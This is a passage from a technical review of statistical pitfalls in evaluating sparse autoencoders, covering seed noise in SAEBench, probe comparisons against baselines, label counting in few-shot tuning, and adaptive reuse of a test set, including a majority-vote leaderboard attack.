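The checkpoint seems to matter least. Many of the scores that Karvonen and colleagues tracked were close to their final level after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens and improved slowly afterwards. In Chanin's 1.5-billion-token runs, sparse-probing scores also rose during training. Late checkpoints of one run are therefore nearly equal in quality. Choosing the highest-scoring one mostly selects for chance differences, so the last checkpoint is a sensible default.

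Choosing a checkpoint by either of two other tests in the suite could select an SAE that had hardly been trained. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one class damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a classifier, such as a reliance on gender when predicting professions. Chanin found that when the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, for all four SAEs.

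Training on less data is different from stopping a run early. Ghosh and colleagues trained separate SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations, by keeping a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the stream, and compared them with SAEs trained on the full 500 million. These were separate runs, so differences between them include whatever varies from one training run to the next. The table gives the average advantage of the full 500 million tokens in one-latent probing on Gemma-2-2B, in percentage points:

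| Type of SAE | Over 5 million | Over 25 million | Over 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (12 settings) | +1.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| BatchTopK (4 settings) | −2.2 | −3.6 | −0.6 |

For ReLU SAEs, the advantage over 5 and 25 million tokens is statistically clear (p-values of 0.008 and 0.005), but the advantage over 50 million is not. BatchTopK SAEs did better on average when trained on less data, but the evidence is weak because there are only four settings and the p-values are 0.050 or more. For example, the wider BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80 scored 0.793 after 5 million tokens and 0.731 after 500 million, although the larger amount of data gave better reconstructions. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of about 170 scored lower with each increase in training data, falling from 0.738 to 0.646. A steady fall is harder to attribute to chance, but it is hard to be sure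 with only one run at each amount of data.

Single-latent scores are noisy partly because different runs learn different latents, and a one-latent probe depends heavily on whether a run happened to learn a good latent for the concept. Ghosh and colleagues matched the latents of each smaller run to those of the full run, counting a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had such a match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

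### Running the same test on the same SAE again

Chanin measured the noise in tests from the SAEBench suite by running them five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE was the Gemma Scope SAE with width 65,000 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation over 5 seeds | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
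| Probing, 113 tasks, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Default probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Default probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
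| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. In the test of automatic descriptions, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active.

The last column is the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can reliably detect. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is itself an estimate from five runs, Chanin uses the 95% limit of a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.78:

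$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

For default one-latent probing, this comes to 3.5 points, which is larger than most of the width and L0 effects in Ghosh and colleagues' table. With 113 tasks, it falls to 0.4 points. Chanin attributes the drop to the larger number of tasks and to choosing the probe's regularisation penalty more carefully, by cross-validation.

The 3.5-point figure comes from the noisiest of four SAEs. The other three, a narrower Gemma Scope SAE and SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, had standard deviations between 0.003 and 0.006 on the same test, which gives thresholds of 1.2 to 2.4 points. On the Llama SAE, the 113-task version was at least as noisy as the default. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. Chanin estimates that the true noise could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

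By Chanin's formula, averaging over three seeds of each SAE lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, and averaging over five lowers it to about 1.5. Chanin's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula. For default one-latent probing, five seeds of each SAE would lower the threshold from 3.5 points to about 1.3.

These thresholds are for two SAEs that the researcher picked in advance, so they are too lenient for a search. If 60 equally good SAEs are each tested once, the best score is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is equally far below it. The average gap of 4.6 standard deviations is larger than the 3.93 that counts as reliable for a single pair. With the noise of default one-latent probing, this gap would be about 4.2 points.

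### Training the same SAE again

A researcher recommending a setting also needs to know how much its score varies between training runs, which reseeding the test can't measure because it leaves the SAE unchanged. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries the training procedure sampled at each step. Each variant had three training seeds, and each run had nine checkpoints after the early phase, which makes 108 measurements per score.

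Chanin then split the variance of each score into three parts: differences between the variants' averages, between training seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing, 113 tasks, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Probing, 113 tasks, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
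| Probing, 113 tasks, 16 latents | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Default probing, 5 latents | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| Default probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The checkpoint column includes improvement during training as well as random movement. Noise alone would also give the variants some share of the variance. In Chanin's simulations of pure noise, that share exceeded 5% about a fifth of the time, 10% about one time in fifty, and 20% less than one time in a thousand. Only seven of the 34 scores passed 20%. Four of these measured basic properties such as reconstruction error. The other three were 113-task probing with one latent, 113-task probing with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For default one-latent probing, chance could explain the variant's share, and the training seed accounted for most of the variance.

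A researcher who trains each variant only once could therefore easily recommend the wrong one. On nine of the 34 scores, including default one-latent probing and 113-task probing with 16 latents, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. If the best of the four variants were chosen at random for each seed, this would happen on about 13 of the 34 scores (38%). As Chanin notes, the count illustrates the problem but is not separate evidence for it.

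The tests distinguish SAEs more reliably when the SAEs differ more. Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with an L0 of 50 or 100. For 113-task probing, the spread between these four SAEs was more than five times the random variation between checkpoints. For default one-latent probing, it was about four times. The tests in the suite also agreed more on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants.

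Whether differences between training seeds count as noise depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. A trained SAE's latents are fixed, so if one of them recognises living rooms well, anyone who downloads that SAE gets the benefit. For that person, differences between seeds are real differences between SAEs, and choosing by score can exploit them. The same differences are noise when a researcher claims that a width of 16,000 is better than one of 65,000, because someone who trains a new SAE at that width will get different latents.

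A score can be repeatable and still measure quality poorly. Chanin tested this by training 35 SAEs, covering five types at seven values of L0 each, on artificial activations made from known concepts. SAEs that recovered the true directions better tended to have higher probing accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs could be expected to learn. But a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with 10 latents, and with 500 latents better SAEs tended to score lower.

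Even on the probing test, with 16 latents and single concepts, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When a task is this easy, large differences in quality hardly affect accuracy, so which SAE scores highest depends mostly on chance.

### Why reseed noise is not sampling error

Reseeding repeats the random steps in running a test, such as drawing the training examples or fitting the probe. If all five runs use the same test texts, the spread between them does not include sampling error, which is how far the score would move with different test texts. A score with small reseed noise could therefore still change on new data. For the SAEs trained on real language models, Chanin does not say whether the test texts changed with the seed.

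In the EEG study, the Alzheimer's dataset has a fixed test set, and fitting a probe to a trained network involves no randomness, so repeated runs give identical scores. Jeon and colleagues report these scores without an error bar because an error bar of zero would mislead. Even without noise between runs, choosing the layer on the 159 test examples raised the reported AUC by an average of 10 points across the six trained networks.

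Reseed noise can also be larger than sampling error. The default test has 35 tasks with 1,000 test examples each, so the sampling error of the average accuracy is about 0.24 points if errors on different tasks are unrelated. With one latent, the reseed noise on the noisiest SAE was 0.9 points, so something besides the test examples must be varying. The choice of latent is a likely candidate, because when a probe uses only one, a small change in the training data can put a different latent first and change the whole classifier.

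Sampling error is usually the bigger concern for a researcher with a single task, who can't reduce it by averaging over tasks. With 300 test examples and true accuracies of 0.80, two probes chosen in advance must differ by 6.4 points for a reliable comparison if their errors are independent, and by 2.0 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The 0.4-point threshold for 113-task probing does not apply to any individual task.

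These measurements make it possible to replace the earlier guess that true accuracies typically differ from their average by one point. The six ReLU SAEs of width 16,000 from Ghosh and colleagues have a standard deviation of about half a point. The typical gaps between widths and between values of L0 in their table correspond to about two points, part of which is noise. For 60 settings, 300 test examples and errors with a correlation of 0.9, the results in percentage points are:

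| Spread of true accuracies | Real gain from choosing | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

A third of the winner's lead is real with the smaller spread, compared with almost nine-tenths with the larger one. Both spreads come from accuracies averaged over 35 tasks, which hides cases where the best setting differs between tasks. The true differences may be larger on a single task, for instance if only the wider SAEs have a latent for living rooms.

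## Comparing a tuned sparse autoencoder with baselines

An accuracy of 0.85 from a sparse probe is evidence for the SAE only if a baseline probe scores lower. Tuning can bias this comparison even when both scores come from an untouched test set, because one method may have used more labels to choose its settings. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 tasks to make this comparison, and they describe their choices in enough detail to work out which helped the SAEs, which helped the baselines, and which made little difference.

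### Conditions that might favour an SAE

With plenty of clean labels, a baseline probe should outperform an SAE probe, because the latents hold somewhat less information than the activation and a sparse probe uses only $k$ of them. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this but hoped SAE probes would do better where labels are scarce or unreliable. If each latent stands for a meaningful concept, a probe restricted to a few latents has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

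So besides standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they tested four difficult ones on Gemma-2-9B:

- **Data scarcity:** 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024.
- **Class imbalance:** 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** wrong labels on up to half of the training examples.
- **Covariate shift:** eight tasks whose test texts differ from the training texts, for instance because they are in another language or name cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

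The baselines were five types of classifier fitted to the activations: logistic regression; PCA regression, which is logistic regression on the main directions of variation; nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the training examples most similar to it; XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees; and a small neural network. Each had ten tuning values. The SAE probes used only logistic regression, but there were six of them, one for each combination of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and a million) and two values of $k$ (16 and 128).

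### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether a practitioner who already has the baselines gains anything from SAE probes. They call their procedure the "quiver of arrows", where each probing method is an arrow. For each task it works as follows:

1. Tune each baseline method by validation AUC.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
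3. Add the SAE probes, pick again by validation AUC from the larger set, and record the test AUC of the new pick.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

With $B$ for the set of baselines and $S$ for the set of SAE probes, the result for one task is

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{B \cup S} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{B}$$

Suppose the best baseline has a validation AUC of 0.91 and a test AUC of 0.90, while the best SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner who sees only the validation scores picks the SAE probe, and the gain in test AUC is −0.02. If the SAE probe's validation AUC were 0.90, the practitioner would keep the baseline and the gain would be zero, however well the SAE probe did on the test set.

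Neither pick uses the test set, so selection doesn't inflate the test AUCs. But validation scores are noisy, so adding a method can lower the average test score. With 1,024 labelled examples, the validation set has only about 205. Suppose the SAE probe is truly one point worse than the best baseline on every task, and the difference between their validation scores has a standard deviation of one point. The SAE probe is then picked by luck on 16% of tasks, which lowers the average test score by 0.16 points. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes gives the probes more chances to be picked by luck. They kept the design because a practitioner would face the same risk.

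The procedure also requires validation data that resemble the test data. Under label noise, some validation labels are wrong, and under covariate shift, the validation texts differ in kind from the test texts. For these two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

### What the comparison found

In standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test AUC. With scarce or imbalanced data, SAE probes were selected on up to 40 tasks, without a meaningful average improvement at any training set size or class balance. Logistic regression also did better on average than SAE probes under label noise and covariate shift. On the living-room task, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because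 it is not active on the French phrase.

With only a few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probes. The results for the smallest training sets depend partly on this rule, so how often the procedure selected SAE probes there is not evidence that they were better. But the rule also meant that the procedure selected SAE probes in many cases with few labels, and on average they had no advantage.

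The team repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no overall benefit, although SAE probes did better on a few tasks.

### How the first results looked better

An earlier version of the work was more favourable to SAEs. In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the study's two lead researchers explain that they had seen SAE probes win on some very noisy datasets, but had been taking the highest test AUC among the methods. When they picked the method by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline was better. They concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

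If the best probe for each task is picked by test AUC, adding six SAE probes to five baselines can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, because the highest of eleven scores can't be lower than the highest of the first five. If all eleven probes are equally good and their errors are independent, the expected maximum rises from 1.16 to 1.59 standard deviations above their true score. For accuracies of 0.80 on 300 test examples, the apparent gain is 1.0 percentage points, even though the SAE probes add nothing. If the errors are correlated at 0.9, the apparent gain is 0.3 points.

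### Where test labels still entered

The final study avoided this mistake, but labels from the 113 tasks still influenced three of its choices.

The choice of layer 20, where the baselines did best, favours the baselines. Luck adds a negligible amount to this advantage. Even picking the best of all 42 layers by average test score over the 113 tasks would inflate the baselines' score by only about 0.2 points, by the earlier calculation for pooled choices. But layer 20 may really suit baselines better than it suits SAE probes. If SAE probes do best at another layer, they are at a disadvantage on every task, and averaging over more tasks would measure that disadvantage more precisely without removing it.

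Choosing L0 and $k$ by average test AUC favours the SAEs, and the appendix calls this "a slight leakage of test data". The team argues that they relied only on trends across many datasets, which they could have given to a practitioner as rules of thumb. They also kept three widths instead of only the best one, to make fewer decisions from test data. Pooling over 113 tasks keeps the leakage small. The SAE probes still lost, so a small bias in their favour can't explain the result.

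The trends for L0 and $k$ came from probes with 1,024 training examples, but the study mainly concerned harder conditions. A larger $k$ did better with 1,024 examples but might do worse with only 16. Kantamneni and colleagues kept $k = 16$ alongside 128 partly because it might overfit less. They made no such allowance for L0, so the SAE probes may have had an unsuitable L0 in the conditions where they were most likely to beat the baselines.

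The last of the three choices was part of a side experiment on whether newer SAE designs make better probes. For each of eight designs, the team averaged every available SAE's test AUC over the tasks and kept the highest average across L0 values. This favours designs whose results vary more from one SAE to the next. Averaging over tasks removes most of the noise from the test sets, but not the variation between training runs, which Chanin found can hide differences between similar SAEs. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the study's conclusions do not depend on taking the maximum.

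### The objection to a single layer

A reader of the blog post argued that even a perfect SAE, one that finds every concept the model represents at layer 20 and reconstructs the activations without error, might lose this comparison. For some tasks, the model may represent the relevant concept as a single direction at another layer but not at layer 20. No latent at layer 20 would then match the label, so a sparse probe limited to a few latents would do badly. A baseline probe could still do fairly well by combining hundreds of directions that are each weakly related to the label. Using one layer for all tasks would therefore hurt SAE probes much more than baselines. The reader proposed adding every method at each of several layers to the quiver.

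The reply accepted that a single layer favours the baselines somewhat, but its author would be surprised if it made a big difference.

*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial activations, so no layer has to be chosen. Supervised probes for individual concepts had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. SAEs can therefore do worse than baselines even when every concept is present in the activations, although the supervised probes were trained on a very large number of labelled examples.

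In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) reused the 113 tasks to compare a language model's own neurons with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of copying its activations. They tested every layer and chose the best one for each task by test AUC. This makes both sets of scores too high, but by similar amounts, because both had the same layers to choose from. The neurons did at least as well as each of the eight transcoders tested. Choosing a layer for each task was therefore not enough for transcoders to beat neurons, though it might still help them against a baseline probe that uses the whole activation, which this comparison did not test.

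Opinions differ on whether the layer should be fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends that a matched comparison hold the model, layer, data split, number of labels and amount of tuning constant. Fixing the layer makes sense for comparing two ways of reading the same activations. But a practitioner who only wants the best classifier has no reason to restrict both methods to one layer. It's then enough to let both methods search the same layers using the same labels.

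### Tuning only one side

If a researcher picks the best of 60 SAEs on the test set and compares it with a single fixed baseline, the SAE's measured advantage includes all of the inflation from selection. In the earlier case with 300 test examples, that inflation would be 1.7 to 5.4 points, depending on how correlated the errors are.

Trying 60 baseline candidates as well would not necessarily cancel the bias, because the inflation also depends on how much the candidates' predictions differ. Sixty logistic regressions that differ only in their penalty make nearly the same predictions, while probes on SAEs from different layers may not. If the predictions of two typical baseline candidates differ on 2% of the 300 test examples and those of two typical SAE probes differ on 10%, the best of 60 scores is too high by 1.3 points for the baselines and 3.0 for the SAEs, which still gives the SAE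 an undeserved lead of 1.7 points. Selecting both the SAE and the baseline on separate validation data avoids the problem, because neither test score is then inflated.

A comparison can be unfair without any misuse of test data if only one method is improved. The probes in the main study used only a text's last token. On a sample of 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried taking each latent's highest value over all tokens, and the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. The team then added a baseline probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and used validation AUC to choose between the single-token and multi-token versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their earlier wins had come from improving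 only the SAE side.

A weak baseline also exaggerates a new method's advantage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested new probe designs on a subset of the 113 tasks. One of its linear probes had a median AUC of 0.814, while the logistic regression from the earlier study had 0.944. Comparing new methods with the weaker probe would have added 0.13 to their lead in AUC, so the paper used the logistic regression as its reference. It also ran each design with 100 random seeds. The median of those runs is fairer to compare with a single baseline than the best run, which is selected from 100 attempts.

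### Validation labels are labels too

If a researcher chooses among 60 SAEs using a validation set and reports the winner's accuracy on an untouched test set, the reported score is unbiased. But the choice used the validation labels, so the researcher should count them as part of the probe's labelled data and should not call the SAE's settings unsupervised.

Research on disentanglement ran into this problem several years before SAEs became popular. In a disentangled representation, each latent corresponds to a single factor behind the data, such as the colour or position of an object in an image. Like SAEs, the networks meant to learn these representations were trained without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained over 12,000 of these networks, using six methods, six settings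 for each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. They asked whether anyone could pick out the good networks without labels.

They found no reliable way. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings that did well on one dataset were only slightly better than random on another:

| Settings chosen on | Share of trials at least as good as a random network |
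|---|---|
| Same dataset and same score, different seed | 80.7% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset and different score | 54.9% |

The method and the setting together explained 59% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from the random seed. So even with a good rule for choosing settings, the researcher could not have told a lucky run from an unlucky one.

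Locatello and colleagues argued against choosing settings by scores that require labels. Someone who has labels could train on them, so the fair comparison would be with methods that do. They added that a good result from one setting and one seed shows only that a good network exists, which doesn't help a practitioner find it. Both arguments apply to a search over SAEs, but the second is weaker for published SAEs, because anyone can download the one that did well.

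### Few-shot learning with many hidden examples

A few hundred extra labels for selection matter less the more labels a method has for training, so they are most of a problem when the method's claimed advantage is that it needs very few labels.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, examined claims about language models that learn a task from a handful of examples. Many earlier studies had used large validation sets to choose the prompt wording or training settings. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned few-shot learning" and argue that it is not few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, the same few examples must be used for both training and selection. They treat choosing the settings on other labelled tasks as a third, separate category.

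One of their experiments closely resembles a search over SAEs. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a collection of eight language tasks, had chosen one of four training checkpoints and one of four values of another setting by validation score. Perez and colleagues repeated the choice among these 16 combinations using only the 32 training examples. The average scores were:

| Choice among the 16 combinations | Average score |
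|---|---|
| Worst | 69.4 |
| Average of all 16 | 73.9 |
| Chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Best by validation score | 77.2 |

Choosing with 32 examples was no better than choosing at random. ADAPET's published score of 77.3 had put it ahead of two earlier methods, which scored 76.8 and 74.1, but it fell behind both without the validation labels. Perez and colleagues conclude that validation examples can give a false appearance of progress.

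Their comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss. The 77.2 is the highest of 16 scores on the same validation examples that produced the ranking, so part of the four-point gap comes from picking the highest score. But cross-validation did not beat a random choice, and that result does not depend on the 77.2.

They found a similar pattern for prompts. With five examples, choosing a prompt by cross-validation closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. The best prompt was again the one with the highest test score.

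Perez and colleagues therefore recommend counting every example that influences any decision as a training example, and comparing a tuned method with ordinary supervised learning that uses the same total number of examples. They also advise against reusing settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. Even a "zero-shot" method, which is given no labelled examples of the task, can depend on labels used in tuning. CLIP, a model that classifies images from written descriptions, had a high zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark after its developers tuned the descriptions using ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

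Schick and Schütze, in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET, one of the two earlier methods, performs well without a validation set if researchers configure it correctly. So good defaults can replace tuning on the task, but labels from other tasks are a likely source of those defaults.

The same issue arises in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, in which Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with as few as one positive example. They set no labels aside for validation in their main results, reasoning that someone with so few examples could not spare any. But they took layer 20 from the 113-task study and relied on its trends when setting $k$ to 1,024. They also tried a second, wider SAE, which did worse. One of their test sets, a collection of spam text messages, is among the 113 tasks, so labels from their own test data had a small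 part in the choice of layer. One task in 113 can hardly have affected the result, but using those labels would still count under a strict reading of Perez and colleagues' rules.

### Sixteen labels to train, a thousand to choose

Suppose a researcher claims that SAE probes are better than baselines when labels are scarce. The researcher trains each probe on 16 labelled sentences, uses 1,000 more labelled sentences to choose among 60 SAEs, and reports the accuracy on a separate test set. The baseline also trains on 16 labelled sentences, but its settings are fixed.

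Assume the baseline and the average SAE probe both have a true accuracy of 0.80. Assume also that the SAE probes' true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points and that their errors have a correlation of 0.9. By the earlier formula for real gains, choosing with 1,000 labels improves true accuracy by about 4.5 points. On average, the researcher reports 0.845 for the SAE and 0.80 for the baseline. Both figures are unbiased, and the chosen SAE probe is better than this baseline, but obtaining it took 1,016 labels, over 60 times as many as the baseline had.

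If the researcher had only the 16 labels for everything, the same formula would give a gain of about 2.5 points. That estimate is optimistic, because the researcher would also have to train the probes on those 16 sentences. At least two of the 4.5 points therefore come from the extra labels.

There are several fair ways to repeat the comparison, and they answer different questions:

| Labels for the SAE probe | Labels for the baseline | A lead for the SAE probe would mean |
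|---|---|---|
| 16 to train, 1,000 to choose | 16 | Little, because the SAE side had far more labels |
| 16 in total | 16 in total | SAEs help when labels are scarce |
| 1,016 in total | 1,016 in total | SAEs help with about a thousand labels |
| 16, plus settings chosen on other tasks | 16, plus settings chosen on other tasks | SAEs help on a new task when similar labelled tasks exist |

In the third row, each side may divide its 1,016 labels between training and selection as it likes. The baseline would probably use most of them for training, and evidence from weakly supervised learning suggests that this could outweigh the SAE's lead. Methods in that field train classifiers on easily obtained labels with many errors, but they often use a small set of correct labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that training on those correct labels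 beat the more sophisticated methods in almost all cases. For most datasets, just over ten correct labels per class were enough. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) also compared weak supervision with a model trained only on the correct labels.

In the 113-task study, Kantamneni and colleagues largely followed the second row for scarce data. With 16 labelled examples, they tuned the probes and picked the method by cross-validation on those 16. They chose only the layer, L0 and $k$ from results pooled over the same 113 tasks, which have about 220,000 test labels in total.

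### Whether a few bits of supervision matter

Counting all 1,000 selection labels as if they had been used to train the probe may seem excessive. Choosing one of 60 SAEs takes at most 5.9 bits from the labels. Fitting the probe takes far more, since picking 16 latents out of 131,000 can use up to 228 bits, and the regression must then set their weights. On this view, choosing the SAE adds very little supervision to the training, and a researcher who reports the choice honestly has nothing to correct.

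*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that a very small number of labels, even inaccurate ones, was enough to choose well among networks trained without labels. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) defends tuning on validation sets of a realistic size. *CAVA* (2026), which uses 2,000 correct labels to judge the value of other training data, notes that holding out a small set for tuning is standard practice and that any baseline with adjustable settings also relies on one. This defence holds when the method and its baselines have the same labels for tuning.

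The bit count is the right measure of how far a choice can inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how many labels the choice needs or how much it improves accuracy. In the example with 1,000 selection labels, a choice of fewer than six bits raised accuracy by 4.5 points. And 5.9 bits are trivial only when the training set is large. Sixteen yes-or-no labels carry at most 16 bits, so choosing the SAE could add more than a third to that. With 1,024 training labels, it could add 0.6%.

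Choosing the right 5.9 bits can also take many labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) calculated that estimating an error rate to within one point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 validation examples. That figure is cautious, since the usual normal approximation gives about 6,100 at an accuracy of 0.80, and comparing two similar classifiers on the same examples takes fewer still. But when the study shrank its validation sets to a tenth the size of the labelled training set, it could no longer distinguish the competing methods.

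Similar SAE probes are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Two probes that disagree on 3.2% of sentences, as in the earlier example, make identical predictions on 16 sentences 59% of the time, so their mistakes on those sentences often give no reason to prefer either. A true difference of two points is twice its standard error only with roughly 300 labelled sentences. The few-label disentanglement study also suggests that labels are more useful in training, since its networks did better still when the labels were used there instead of only to choose among finished networks.

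## What adaptive data analysis proves about reusing a test set

The inflation formulas so far assume that a researcher lists every SAE before looking at any test score. Researchers usually choose some SAEs after seeing how earlier ones scored. For example, someone tests a few SAEs, notices that the wide ones did well, then trains an even wider one and tests it on the same examples. Those examples are no longer a fresh sample for judging the new SAE, because the earlier scores on them led the researcher to train it. The theory of adaptive data analysis shows how far test scores can differ from true accuracy in this situation.

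### Queries that depend on earlier answers

The standard model comes from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). An analyst wants to learn about an unknown distribution, but someone else holds the only data, a sample of $n$ independent examples. The analyst sends queries, each a function that gives every possible example a number between 0 and 1. The true answer is the function's average over the distribution, and the simplest reply is its average over the sample.

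Test accuracy fits this model. For a classifier $f$, take the query

$$\phi_f(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its true answer is the classifier's true accuracy, and its sample average is the test accuracy. Testing $k$ classifiers on one test set therefore means sending $k$ queries to one sample. In the adaptive version, each query may depend on all the earlier queries and their answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$:

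$$\phi_t = \mathcal{A}(\phi_1, a_1, \dots, \phi_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The model puts no restriction on the rule $\mathcal{A}$, so the analyst could be a careful researcher, an automatic tuning program or an opponent trying to fool the test. Because a guarantee for this model holds for all of them, it can be far too pessimistic for an honest researcher.

The largest error among the $k$ sample averages is at most of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ if the analyst fixes all $k$ queries in advance, but it can be of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ if the analyst chooses them adaptively and always receives the exact sample average. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call this difference an exponential loss in $k$. Increasing $k$ from 60 to 3,600 multiplies $\sqrt{\log k}$ by 1.4 and $\sqrt{k}$ by 7.7.

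### A majority vote of random guesses

A simple attack shows that errors of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ really can occur. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe it as a way to cheat in a machine learning competition. Suppose that a test set has 300 examples and that coin flips decided their labels, so no classifier can be right on more than half of new examples. The attacker does the following:

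1. Submit 60 classifiers that guess at random, and note each one's test accuracy.
2. Reverse every classifier that scored below 50%, so that its "yes" becomes "no".
3. Submit a 61st classifier that takes a majority vote of the 60.

The sampling noise in each score is 2.9 points. After the reversals every classifier scores at least 50%, and the average is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \times 2.9 = 2.3$ points above it. On any one test example, each classifier is therefore right with probability 0.523. The classifiers guess independently, so on average 31.4 of the 60 vote for the correct label, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The majority is correct when that number exceeds 30, which happens about 64% of the time. In general, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

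$$\text{expected score of the vote} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where the approximation holds for $k$ well below $n$. For 300 examples, the formula gives these scores:

| Random classifiers, $k$ | Best single classifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 56% |
| 60 | 57% | 64% |
| 300 | 58% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 93% |

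Every classifier in the table has an accuracy of 50% on new data. Blum and Hardt's version discards the classifiers that scored below 50% instead of reversing them. This leaves about 30 of the 60, and their vote scores about 60%.

The attack is barely adaptive. Feldman and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose all the random classifiers in advance, so only the final vote depends on the scores. Dwork and colleagues give a similar example with measurements instead of classifiers. An analyst has $n$ samples of $d$ unrelated measurements whose true averages are all zero. The analyst adds the measurements whose sample averages are positive and subtracts the rest. The scaled sum has a true average of zero but an expected sample average of $\sqrt{2d/\pi n}$, or 0.36 standard deviations for 60 measurements and 300 samples. In both examples, the analyst combines many small chance deviations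 in the sample so that they add up instead of cancelling.

### Counting what the analyst might have submitted

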